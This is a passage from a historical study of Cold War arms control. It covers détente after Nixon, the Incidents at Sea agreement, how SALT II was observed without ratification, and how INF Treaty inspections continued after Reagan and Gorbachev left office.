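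One private understanding was lost when Nixon left. At their last summit, Brezhnev had suggested a treaty under which each superpower would help the other if anyone attacked it with nuclear weapons. Nixon called the idea interesting. In October, Brezhnev assured Kissinger that he had never shown anyone the record of that talk and still held the same view, according to minutes held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. When Kissinger asked, Brezhnev confirmed that the United States would have to support the Soviet Union even if the attacker were West Germany, a NATO ally.

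The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) shows that Ford had to ask Brezhnev at Vladivostok what he and Nixon had discussed. Brezhnev explained the idea again and said that nothing had come of it. It would probably have failed under Nixon too, because of what it would have done to NATO. Still, Ford knew about it only from a briefing and Brezhnev's account, and the same would have been true if Nixon and Brezhnev had reached an agreement.

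Brezhnev's health was also failing. Anatoly Chernyaev, a senior official in the Communist Party's International Department, wondered more than once in his 1975 diary whether Brezhnev was preparing to retire. He wrote that people were talking openly about the "senility of the government". That December he spent nearly two weeks at a country house helping to prepare a speech for Brezhnev, and in his notes he described Brezhnev's mental and physical decline, according to the National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1975* (2015).

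Brezhnev thus changed a great deal between 1972 and 1976 without leaving office, and a study that counted only leaders' departures would miss this. It is hard to say how much his decline affected policy. The arms limits held throughout, which suggests that routine compliance did not need a vigorous general secretary. A leader's vigor may have mattered more for negotiating new agreements.

#### Angola, and a word dropped

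Angola became independent from Portugal in November 1975, in the middle of a civil war. The Soviet Union armed one side and Cuba sent it troops. The United States secretly backed that side's opponents until Congress cut off the money. Many Americans saw the Soviet intervention as the kind of attempt to gain unilateral advantage that the Basic Principles had ruled out.

By then détente had become a liability for Ford at home. Ronald Reagan was attacking it in his campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, and in March 1976 Ford said he no longer used the word, preferring "peace through strength". The last chapter of the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* (2012) covers the months from February 1976 under the title "Détente and the 1976 Presidential Election".

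### What lasted

| Agreement | Form | What each side could check | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Ratified treaty with no end date | Missile-defence sites, by satellite | In force until the US withdrawal in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement | Five-year agreement that Congress approved | Missile launchers, by satellite | Expired in 1977; observed until 1986 |
| Basic Principles | Declaration | Nothing specific | Little force by 1976 |
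| Prevention of Nuclear War | Executive agreement | Nothing specific | Little visible effect in the 1973 war |
| Incidents at Sea | Working procedure between navies | Conduct of ships and aircraft, at first hand | Annual meeting still held in 2021 |
| Trade agreement | Agreement awaiting notices of acceptance | Tariffs and credit | Never took effect |

The naval agreement survived worse relations than those that undid the declarations. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that the Soviets had repeatedly harassed the *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises. The navy's chief considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation. He argued that the review existed to deal with such complaints, so the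 Americans should use it. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), the American delegation went to Moscow but turned down the more lavish entertainment, and its rather annoyed hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The annual review meetings changed how both sides behaved. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

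The US and Russian navies kept meeting after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, although the US Navy had otherwise given up regular contact (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief*, 2016). They met again in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has made the agreement's status less clear. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that such agreements had long been in force between Russia and many NATO countries, but *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Карташов, 2026) does not report that the embassy named the United States.

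This agreement required little of either side. It limited no weapons, both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and breaking the rules gave a captain almost no strategic advantage. That it lasted so long shows that a working procedure can survive without friendly leaders, at least where neither side has much reason to cheat.

Much the same is true of the Interim Agreement. In 1977 the two governments extended it through matching announcements made two days apart, without signing anything new. Even so, both broadly kept to its limits until 1986, nearly twelve years after Nixon left office. But *SALT Treaties* calls those limits modest and the agreement insignificant as arms control, in contrast to the ABM Treaty.

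The ABM Treaty is the more impressive case, because it kept both countries from building missile defenses that powerful people in each wanted. In July 1974, five weeks before he resigned, Nixon signed a protocol with Brezhnev that cut the permitted sites from two per country to one. Ford ratified it in March 1976, the same month he said he no longer used the word "détente".

In 1972 the United States formally stated that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The five years ran out under Carter without such an agreement, but he stayed in the treaty. The treaty also survived a Soviet violation. In 1989 Moscow admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the terms and agreed to dismantle it.

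The trade agreement was far more specific than the Basic Principles, but precise terms were not enough, because it depended on a benefit that Nixon had promised and only Congress could deliver. Congress passed Jackson–Vanik instead. That law was still in place in January 2012, although presidents had waived it for Russia every year since 1994, according to The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Scrap Law for Cooperation*.

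### Did Nixon's departure cause the decline?

Détente was already in trouble while Nixon was president. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it added a resolution urging him not to accept any future treaty that left the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Early the next year, months after Nixon's landslide re-election, 76 senators backed Jackson's trade amendment, more than the two thirds needed to override a veto. On the day Ford took office, Kissinger warned Gromyko that the change of president would not end the criticism of the past year.

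A better argument for blaming Nixon's fall is that it weakened the presidency, not that it ended his friendship with Brezhnev. Stoessel expected Watergate to convince the Soviets that Congress mattered more than they had thought. Kissinger told Ford in November 1974 that America's standing in the world was a real problem, with a president and a vice president "hounded out", according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). An undamaged president might have won better trade terms and kept money going to Angola. This argument is plausible, but any scandal that weakened a president would have had the same effect, whether or not Brezhnev liked him.

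Nixon's departure does not clearly explain Soviet conduct in Africa either. The Portuguese revolution that gave Moscow an opportunity in Angola took place in April 1974, while Nixon was still in office. Moscow had been willing to press its interests in the Middle East during his presidency, and Stoessel expected it to keep doing so under Ford. Brezhnev might have held back in Angola for Nixon's sake, but nothing he said at Vladivostok suggests that.

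A deeper problem was that the two governments had never agreed on what the declarations meant. The Soviets drafted the Basic Principles and the Americans accepted them almost unchanged, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, which argues that the text "papered over" the conflicting interests central to the rivalry. In 1973 the Politburo debated how to square peaceful coexistence with the class struggle, according to the National Security Archive's introduction to Chernyaev's diary for that year. Chernyaev wrote in 1974 that the West was demanding an ideological détente, which was "unthinkable for us", according to the National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1974* (2014).

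Each side could therefore accuse the other of breaking the same document. Americans could cite the clause on unilateral advantage against Soviet policy in Angola. Brezhnev told Ford that he and Nixon had agreed from the outset not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and that he held this principle sacred. By that standard, an American law about emigration from the Soviet Union violated the agreement.

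The dispute over what the two countries had agreed to came up in Ford's first week. When fighting resumed in Cyprus, Moscow reminded Ford of their agreement to prevent dangerous situations and proposed that they jointly guarantee the island's independence. Kissinger had just advised Ford to avoid any hint of a "condominium", meaning joint rule over other countries' affairs. The Soviets wanted a share in managing crises, while the Americans mainly wanted Soviet restraint. Nixon and Brezhnev's good relations had allowed them to leave that difference unsettled, but it would have caused trouble even if Nixon had stayed.

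Nixon would have left office in January 1977 even if he had not resigned. By then the declarations had lost most of their force and the trade agreement had been abandoned, but the ABM Treaty lasted another 25 years.

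## Why SALT II went unratified and was still observed

When Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977, he inherited a half-finished treaty. Ford and Brezhnev had settled its ceilings at Vladivostok, but their negotiators had got stuck on American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber that the Americans called the Backfire. Carter thought the ceilings were too high, so he asked for a different deal instead of seeking a compromise on those two weapons and signing.

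### Carter reopens the terms

In March 1977 Carter sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with two proposals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the main one added significant cuts and limits on new weapons to the Vladivostok terms. The fallback stayed close to those terms and left the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles for a later treaty. The Soviets rejected both as inconsistent with what they had agreed with Ford.

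The Soviets also disliked Carter's approach. He had announced his proposals publicly before sending them to Moscow, where officials were used to receiving proposals in confidence, and he was criticising the Soviet record on human rights. The historian Matthew Oyos thinks Carter saw negotiation as a formality, because he assumed that responsible leaders would accept deep cuts if the United States seriously offered them.

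In Wolford's model of bargaining, successors can reopen the agreements they inherit. Carter tried, but Brezhnev held him to Ford's terms. The treaty that Carter signed two years later resembled the one he had inherited, with some additions. The change of president probably delayed the treaty, but it is hard to say by how much, because Ford's negotiators had already spent two years on the same two weapons. The Soviets also postponed the signing summit after Carter recognised Communist China in December 1978. Oyos estimates that Carter lost three to four months that he needed for the Senate as a result.

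Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Two days earlier, Brezhnev had handed Carter a written statement about the Backfire bomber and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty. He also asked Brezhnev to cut strategic arms by 5% a year while the treaty lasted, and Brezhnev refused.

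The treaty was to run until the end of 1985. It capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower caps for launchers of missiles that carried several warheads. The holdings below add up the categories in the declarations both sides signed at Vienna, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces.

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling | US holdings, June 1979 | Soviet holdings, June 1979 |
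|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles based on land | 820 | 550 | 608 |

On these figures, the Soviets had to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the Americans 33. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* puts the Soviet cut at roughly 270 and counts American forces as below the limits. Both sides had room to build in the other three categories. The treaty also allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, a rule that later caused a lot of trouble.

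Each side would check the other's compliance by national technical means alone, so the negotiators wrote rules to make that possible. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so once either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty barred both sides from encrypting the radio signals from their missile tests if doing so would impede verification. It also banned one Soviet missile, the SS-16, largely because it shared parts with a shorter-range missile and the Americans feared they could not tell the two apart.

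### Short of 67 votes

The two-thirds rule meant that Carter needed 67 votes if every senator voted. Early in the campaign, Alan Cranston, the Senate majority whip, counted 40 senators strongly in favour and ten leaning that way, 30 firmly or probably opposed, and 20 undecided, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. If Carter held all 50 supporters, he still needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators.

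Opponents of the treaty had organised early. The Committee on the Present Danger, formed to warn Americans about Soviet military power, included Paul Nitze, a former arms control negotiator. He and Senator Henry Jackson, among others, argued that the treaty left the Soviets too much room to improve their missiles and that the United States could not verify it with confidence. Some critics cared little about the details. Two months before the negotiators finished, a group of retired officers called the treaty an "act of phased surrender", as The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* recounts. Carter was also a weak advocate. His approval rating fell below 40% in 1978 and, after a recovery, he was in political trouble again by mid-1979.

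In July 1979 American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had what appeared to be a combat brigade in Cuba. According to The National Interest, they reached this conclusion by reviewing information they already held, not because the Soviets had done anything new. Vance had meanwhile appeared to deny the brigade's existence in a letter to Senator Richard Stone of Florida, as Time's *The Storm over Cuba* reports. In September, after the news came out, Carter said that the status quo was "not acceptable", but added that the brigade had no means of attacking the United States.

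Brezhnev wrote to Carter on 27 September that he highly valued their conversations in Vienna, and asked him to drop the "artificially contrived issue" of Soviet troops in Cuba (Wilson Center, 1979). Carter responded with a speech and some minor measures. Frank Church, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, planned to propose that the treaty not take effect until the president certified that the troops would not engage in combat, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T*.

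The treaty survived the dispute over the brigade. *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reported that by late October the treaty had passed what might have been its last major test in Church's committee, and that the majority leader, Robert Byrd, said he was inclined to support it. Byrd still expected a vote that year. A tax bill then delayed the Senate, and the Armed Services Committee wanted time to study projections of military spending. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* describes the debate slipping into the presidential primaries, a delay likely to help the treaty's opponents.

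On 17 December Carter answered 19 senators who had written to him about the treaty and the military balance. They included John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and Stone. In his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), Carter offered them meetings and said he was confident of "prompt ratification". Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the floor debate. He still believed in the treaty, according to the *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980), but thought it "inappropriate at this time" for the Senate to consider it.

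Edward Rowny, a retired general who had negotiated with the Soviets and then testified against the treaty, thought Carter had lost the fight for ratification before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In his oral history, *Edward L. Rowny*, he put the treaty's support at about 55 votes and said it had been "dead in the water for several months" by then. Rowny was not neutral, and he was soon advising Ronald Reagan's campaign, but reporting from the time partly supports him. Mohr (1980), in *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, wrote that even before the Afghan crisis, informal polls of uncommitted senators had pointed to a serious possibility of defeat. Reagan said the invasion had given Carter a convenient way to avoid a defeat. Oyos is less certain and thinks the vote had become too close to call.

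These accounts can be reconciled. With 55 votes, Carter was 12 short. If none of the 19 senators was among the 55, he needed 12 of them. That would have been difficult but not hopeless, since they were still willing to talk. So the treaty was probably headed for defeat before the invasion of Afghanistan, but it could still have passed. The invasion ended its chances, and by the first week of January there was wide agreement that the Senate would reject it if it voted soon. The brigade mattered less, except perhaps by using up time.

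### Reagan keeps Carter's limits

In February 1979, before SALT II was finished, the Federation of American Scientists (1979) asked whether the treaty's supporters would give up if they won a majority in the Senate but not the two thirds needed to approve it. Neither government gave up on the treaty. In 1980, when relations were worse than they had been for years, Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

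Reagan had criticised the treaty throughout his campaign. When the two men met at the White House on 20 November 1980, Carter set out the advantages of honouring its terms, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In 1981 Reagan's administration told Moscow that it would not ratify the treaty. A country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, so this message ended that duty. According to *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council*, only a political commitment remained.

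Reagan made that commitment on 31 May 1982, promising to "refrain from actions which undercut" the existing agreements so long as the Soviets showed equal restraint. In the 1985 *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*, Robert McFarlane pointed out that complying with an agreement means observing all of it, whereas a "no undercut" policy might permit breaches that the country could later reverse. He also called the policy "fairly painless to date", because the United States had dismantled only old missiles and submarines.

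Staying within the limits was about to become more painful, because the navy was introducing new Trident submarines and would have to scrap serviceable Poseidon submarines to make room for them. Reagan's advisers gave him five options in June 1985. He wrote in his diary, quoted in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, that he did not have the answer yet. A week later he chose to dismantle one Poseidon, the *Sam Rayburn*, and give the Soviets more time to correct what he considered violations.

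The Soviets were dissatisfied. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, George Shultz wrote that Anatoly Dobrynin, still ambassador in Washington, had complained to him that "you are putting us on probation". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* that Moscow's official news agency had accused the Americans of "crawling" out of the treaty.

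#### The charges against the Soviet Union

Reagan's main complaint was about the SS-25, a mobile missile. The treaty allowed only one new type of missile, and his administration considered the SS-25 a second. He also accused the Soviets of encrypting test signals, hiding which missiles belonged to which launchers, and exceeding the overall ceiling on launchers and bombers. The Soviets denied violating the treaty.

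Reagan's officials disagreed about how serious this was. At a meeting in March 1986, John Whitehead, standing in for Shultz, said the Soviets had shown restraint in their numbers, while Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said they were over the limit by about two Poseidons' worth (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*). Two Poseidon submarines carried 32 missiles, so even Adelman claimed an excess of little more than 1%.

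Adelman's figure also suggests that the largest cut in the treaty never happened. If the Soviets had kept the 2,504 launchers and bombers they declared at Vienna, they would have been 254 over the lower ceiling of 2,250. They may have made most of that reduction voluntarily, but it is more likely that Adelman was measuring from what they had when they signed. The two sides seem to have frozen their forces near existing levels, which is less than SALT II required.

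#### The end of the policy

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, and he called SALT II a "fundamentally flawed and unratified treaty" (Reagan Library, 1986). But in the same statement he ordered the navy to dismantle two more Poseidon submarines, because refuelling them was poor value. That kept the country within the limits until late in the year, when the air force would finish fitting cruise missiles to its 131st B-52 bomber.

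In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, advised Reagan that exceeding the limit just before the November elections would turn a technical question into a partisan one. The bomber that took the American total past 1,320 landed at its base in Texas on 28 November. Mikhail Gorbachev called this a "major mistake", according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*.

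The United States had kept to the numerical limits for more than seven years, during which the presidency had changed hands once and the Soviet leadership three times.

### What held the limits in place

The most obvious explanation is that observing the treaty required little sacrifice. In 1985 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, expected continued restraint to have little effect on their modernisation plans for two or three years (Kelley, in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)*). The timing of the breach also fits this explanation. In April 1986 two of Vice President Bush's aides explained that by November the United States would have no more submarines to trade for the 131st bomber (Gregg and Watson, in *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*).

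Cost was only part of the explanation. In November, two Poseidon submarines identical to those Reagan had just scrapped were due for overhaul. He could have retired them and stayed within the limit, but according to Poindexter, Reagan's advisers unanimously recommended overhauling them and deploying the bomber anyway. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had said in April that he doubted any of the proposed steps would affect the military balance. By then, Reagan was abandoning the limit largely to protest Soviet violations.

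Some of his officials had also worried about what the Soviets would do without limits. Shultz, reasoning like a player in the repeated game, argued in 1985 that the limits favoured the United States because Soviet missile factories were already running and could expand output quickly. The following April he said the Soviets were "ready to expand", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

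Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied that the Soviets could add 7,000 warheads without breaking the limits. He had a point, since SALT II capped launchers, not total warheads. But by Reagan's account, the Soviets had built up to within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 ceilings by May 1986. Reagan offered this as proof that the treaty was too loose, but it also means the ceilings were about to restrict Soviet forces when he abandoned them, which supports Shultz.

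Satellites made this kind of reciprocity possible because they let each side count most of the other's launchers. Satellites were less useful for the disputed provisions. Photographs could show that the SS-25 existed but not whether it counted as a new type of missile, and encrypted test signals made such questions harder to answer.

Allies and Congress also put pressure on Reagan to observe the treaty. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, discussed the SALT limits at length with Shultz just before the 1985 decision, according to Burt's *Briefing for President on Meeting with Mrs. Thatcher* (1985). Nitze, who had campaigned against the treaty in 1979 and now advised Reagan, told him in April 1986 that there was "no point in alienating Congress and our Allies". Reagan needed Congress to pay for new missiles. Later that year the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for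 weapons that would break the SALT II ceilings, as Norris, Cochran and colleagues record, but Reagan broke them anyway.

The minutes do not show which of these reasons mattered most to Reagan, but none of them depended on his liking the treaty or trusting the Soviet leadership.

### Neither ratified nor friendly

SALT II is strong evidence that an arms limit can last without ratification. The treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if it had been ratified, and the United States kept observing its limits for almost eleven months after that date.

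Personal rapport explains American observance no better, since observance ended just as Reagan's relationship with Gorbachev was beginning. Reagan had kept to the limits for nearly five years before his first summit with a Soviet leader, when he met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. He renounced the limits six months after that meeting and broke them less than seven weeks after the two men met again at Reykjavik.

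There are two reasons to be cautious about generalizing from SALT II. Its limits were undemanding for most of the period, and hostile leaders might not have kept painful ones. The lack of ratification also weakened the treaty. The Soviet reduction to 2,250 probably never took place, and Reagan cited the treaty's unratified status when he abandoned it.

Because SALT II was never ratified, Reagan had to keep deciding whether to comply, and each new Trident submarine raised the question again. A ratified treaty would have stayed in force by default until it expired or a president withdrew. Weinberger complained that the question would return continually, and Adelman warned Reagan in March 1986 that the longer he abided by SALT II, the more it became "the Reagan treaty and less the Carter treaty".

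## The INF Treaty and its inspections after Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, after doing much of the bargaining in person. At Reykjavik in October 1986, they agreed to limit each side to 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, with none in Europe, and Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspection in principle. In July 1987 he agreed to give up the missiles altogether, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, which reprints the treaty and its protocols.

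The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. When Reagan left office less than eight months later, the two countries had destroyed fewer than half of the missiles. They destroyed the last one in May 1991, seven months before Gorbachev resigned.

The treaty was far more demanding than SALT II. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, the mobile three-warhead missiles that had alarmed Western Europe. The United States destroyed 846, including 234 Pershing IIs.

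### How the inspections worked

Verification began with an exchange of lists giving the number and location of each side's missiles, launchers and bases, down to map coordinates. Each government had to update its lists every six months and report any missile movement within 48 hours of its completion. The two governments sent these messages through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent communications offices they had agreed in September 1987 to create.

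Inspectors then checked the lists on the ground. The counts below come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

| Inspection | When | What inspectors checked | US visits by June 1994 | Soviet and Russian visits by June 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July–August 1988 | That the initial lists were accurate | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 1988–1991 | That the other side destroyed its missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
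| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's closure | That missile work there had stopped | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Until May 2001 | That declared and former sites held nothing illegal | 105 | 105 |

Short-notice inspections gave the host little time to hide anything. The visiting team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but did not name the site until at least four hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop all missiles and launchers from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could search for 24 hours. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned missile, but the host's escorts took the photographs.

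Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. The Soviet Union had declared 133 sites. If the Americans had chosen 20 of them at random each year, each site would have had a 15% chance of a visit that year. If the Soviets had cheated at five sites, the chance of a visit to at least one would have been 56%. At 10 visits a year, it would have fallen to 33%. These odds apply only to declared sites, because inspectors had no right to visit any others.

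#### The factory gates

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still building the SS-25, the intercontinental missile that Reagan had complained about under SALT II. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20, so up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory and watched its gates around the clock to make sure no SS-20s left disguised as SS-25s. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

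Any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave Votkinsk through a single exit with one road and one railway line. The inspectors could weigh and measure the cargo, use an imaging machine to see inside a missile's canister, and have canisters opened eight times a year. They could let smaller vehicles go without further checks.

The treaty also made satellites more useful. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to comply and had to keep the missiles on display until twelve hours after receiving the request.

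Disputes went to the Special Verification Commission, which met in Geneva whenever either side asked. It could also revise inspection procedures without amending the treaty, so practical changes did not need the Senate's approval. By May 2001 it had met 26 times and made 16 amendments to its main working document, according to the State Department.

### The record after the leaders left

The running totals in the first three rows below come from Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), those for 1994 from the On-Site Inspection Agency, and those for 2001 from International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). None of the totals include the monitoring at the factory gates.

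| By the end of | Leaders in office | US inspections | Soviet or successor states' inspections | Soviet missiles destroyed | US missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev | 244 | 96 | 945 | 324 |
| May 1990 | George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev | 346 | 142 | 1,646 | 495 |
| May 1991 | George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev | 421 | 207 | 1,846 | 846 |
| June 1994 | Clinton and Yeltsin | 459 | 275 | 1,846 | 846 |
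| May 2001 | George W. Bush and Putin | 540 | 311 | 1,846 | 846 |

(The State Department's fact sheet credits the United States with 851 inspections and the other side with 540. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, somebody probably mistook the combined total for the American one.)

Reagan's departure does not seem to have slowed the treaty's implementation. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported in June that both countries were destroying their missiles ahead of schedule.

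The dissolution of the Soviet Union was a harder test, because twelve new states now shared the Soviet side of the treaty. Six had sites the Americans could inspect. Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan took an active part, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, agreed to take a smaller role. The parties had to agree on how to divide the costs, and they opened new entry points for inspectors in Minsk, Kiev and Almaty. The On-Site Inspection Agency reported in 1994 that the break-up had not affected inspections.

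The American inspections at Votkinsk also continued. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse from California, joined the team there in February 1991. In a letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, she described twelve-hour shifts at the gate and a living area of about two and a half acres, which inspectors could leave only with permission and an escort. She wrote the letter in November 1992, eleven months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

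But the INF Treaty was easy for the new states to take on because the bases they inherited were empty, whereas START I required three of them to give up working nuclear weapons they had inherited.

The two sides' interest in inspections was also becoming unequal. By June 1994 each had used all 105 short-notice visits available to it so far, and each could make 80 more before the inspections ended. Judging by the totals above, the Americans used nearly all of those 80 and the successor states fewer than half. This inference is tentative because the governments counted inspections differently. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) gives 440 inspections by the Russian side.

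### Why inspections might sustain an agreement

Inspections produce evidence that a new leader can use without trusting anybody on the other side. Under the INF Treaty, an inspector and an escort both signed each measurement, and the team leader handed over a written report within two hours of the end of the inspection. A president who had never met Gorbachev could compare the number of missiles the Soviets had declared with the number American officers had counted. In the repeated game, a deal can survive more doubt about who will be in office when cheating is more likely to be noticed.

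Inspections also create organisations whose staff have a reason to want inspections to continue. Reagan ordered the Pentagon to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, four months before the Senate approved the treaty. Harahan records that planners expected it to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. It started smaller, with about 200 staff and an operating budget of $40 million in the 1989 financial year, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Fiscal Year 1989 Evaluation* (1989). The full cost is uncertain because, as GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) found, departments did not always record treaty spending separately and the figures left out the salaries of full-time military staff.

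The agency had 517 people by 1991 and 760 by 1994, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. *Poking and prying for peace*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, suggested that the agency might be "immune from budget cuts". Moscow had its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Lifflander (2012) describes in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. In 2001, a general from the Russian defence ministry's centre was still announcing inspectors' rotations.

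It is less clear whether these organisations helped keep the INF Treaty alive. The American agency grew by taking on new treaties, including START, after finishing most of its INF work. Its staff therefore had a greater stake in arms inspections generally than in this treaty.

#### The X-ray dispute at Votkinsk

Inspections also give officials a way to settle disputes before they reach national leaders. The most serious dispute began in February 1990, a year after Reagan left office, over CargoScan, the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk. Soviet officials objected to its safety rules, its operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. By agreement, the railcar stayed in an American building under constant watch while both governments considered what to do.

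On 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested that this denied his government its treaty rights. He had the canister opened, as the inspection protocol allowed, and his team looked inside. Two more railcars left that day without a scan.

Secretary of State James Baker complained to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent a small group of experts, who spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode "a rare low point" in carrying out the treaty.

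The dispute was serious enough to reach the foreign ministers, but they handed it back to technicians. The inspectors always had some way to check what was leaving the plant, because they could still measure and open canisters. Smaller problems seldom reached the ministers. At Magna, the American and Soviet team chiefs dealt with many of them in weekly meetings.

These officials may have had personal relationships of their own. The Americans changed their team leader at Votkinsk more than a dozen times in the first three years, which suggests that inspections there did not depend on any one officer. On the commission, by contrast, the American representative, Steven Steiner, thanked his Russian colleague Mikhail Strel'tsov in 2001 for "13 years of productive work together". The treaty may have outlasted Reagan and Gorbachev partly because two diplomats who knew each other well stayed in their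 jobs.

#### Destroying the weapons early

The treaty also set early deadlines for the work that would be hardest to undo. Both sides had to destroy their shorter-range missiles within 18 months and everything else within three years. Four months after Reagan left office, the Soviets had destroyed just over half of their missiles. A successor who disliked the treaty would have had to build new missiles to restore the old force, giving the other side time to notice and respond before he gained much.

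This is probably the best explanation for why the treaty survived the Soviet collapse so smoothly, although inspectors were not strictly necessary for that. West Germany and several East European states owned similar missiles that the treaty did not cover. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, those governments chose to destroy their missiles too, without INF inspectors. But they did not finish until 2002, eleven years after the superpowers.

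The treaty banned any new missile in the same range, but both governments still knew how to make them after destroying the old ones. A government that wanted a new missile would develop a different model, probably at a different factory.

### From the last inspection to the end of the treaty

The treaty limited inspections to 13 years but set no end date for the ban itself. In December 2000 the United States and Russia signed an agreement on ending the inspections, which stopped on 31 May 2001. An American official said that governments could still check compliance by satellite and other means, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk plant under START. Russia had the same right to monitor a US plant but did not exercise it, according to the Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*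 (2001).

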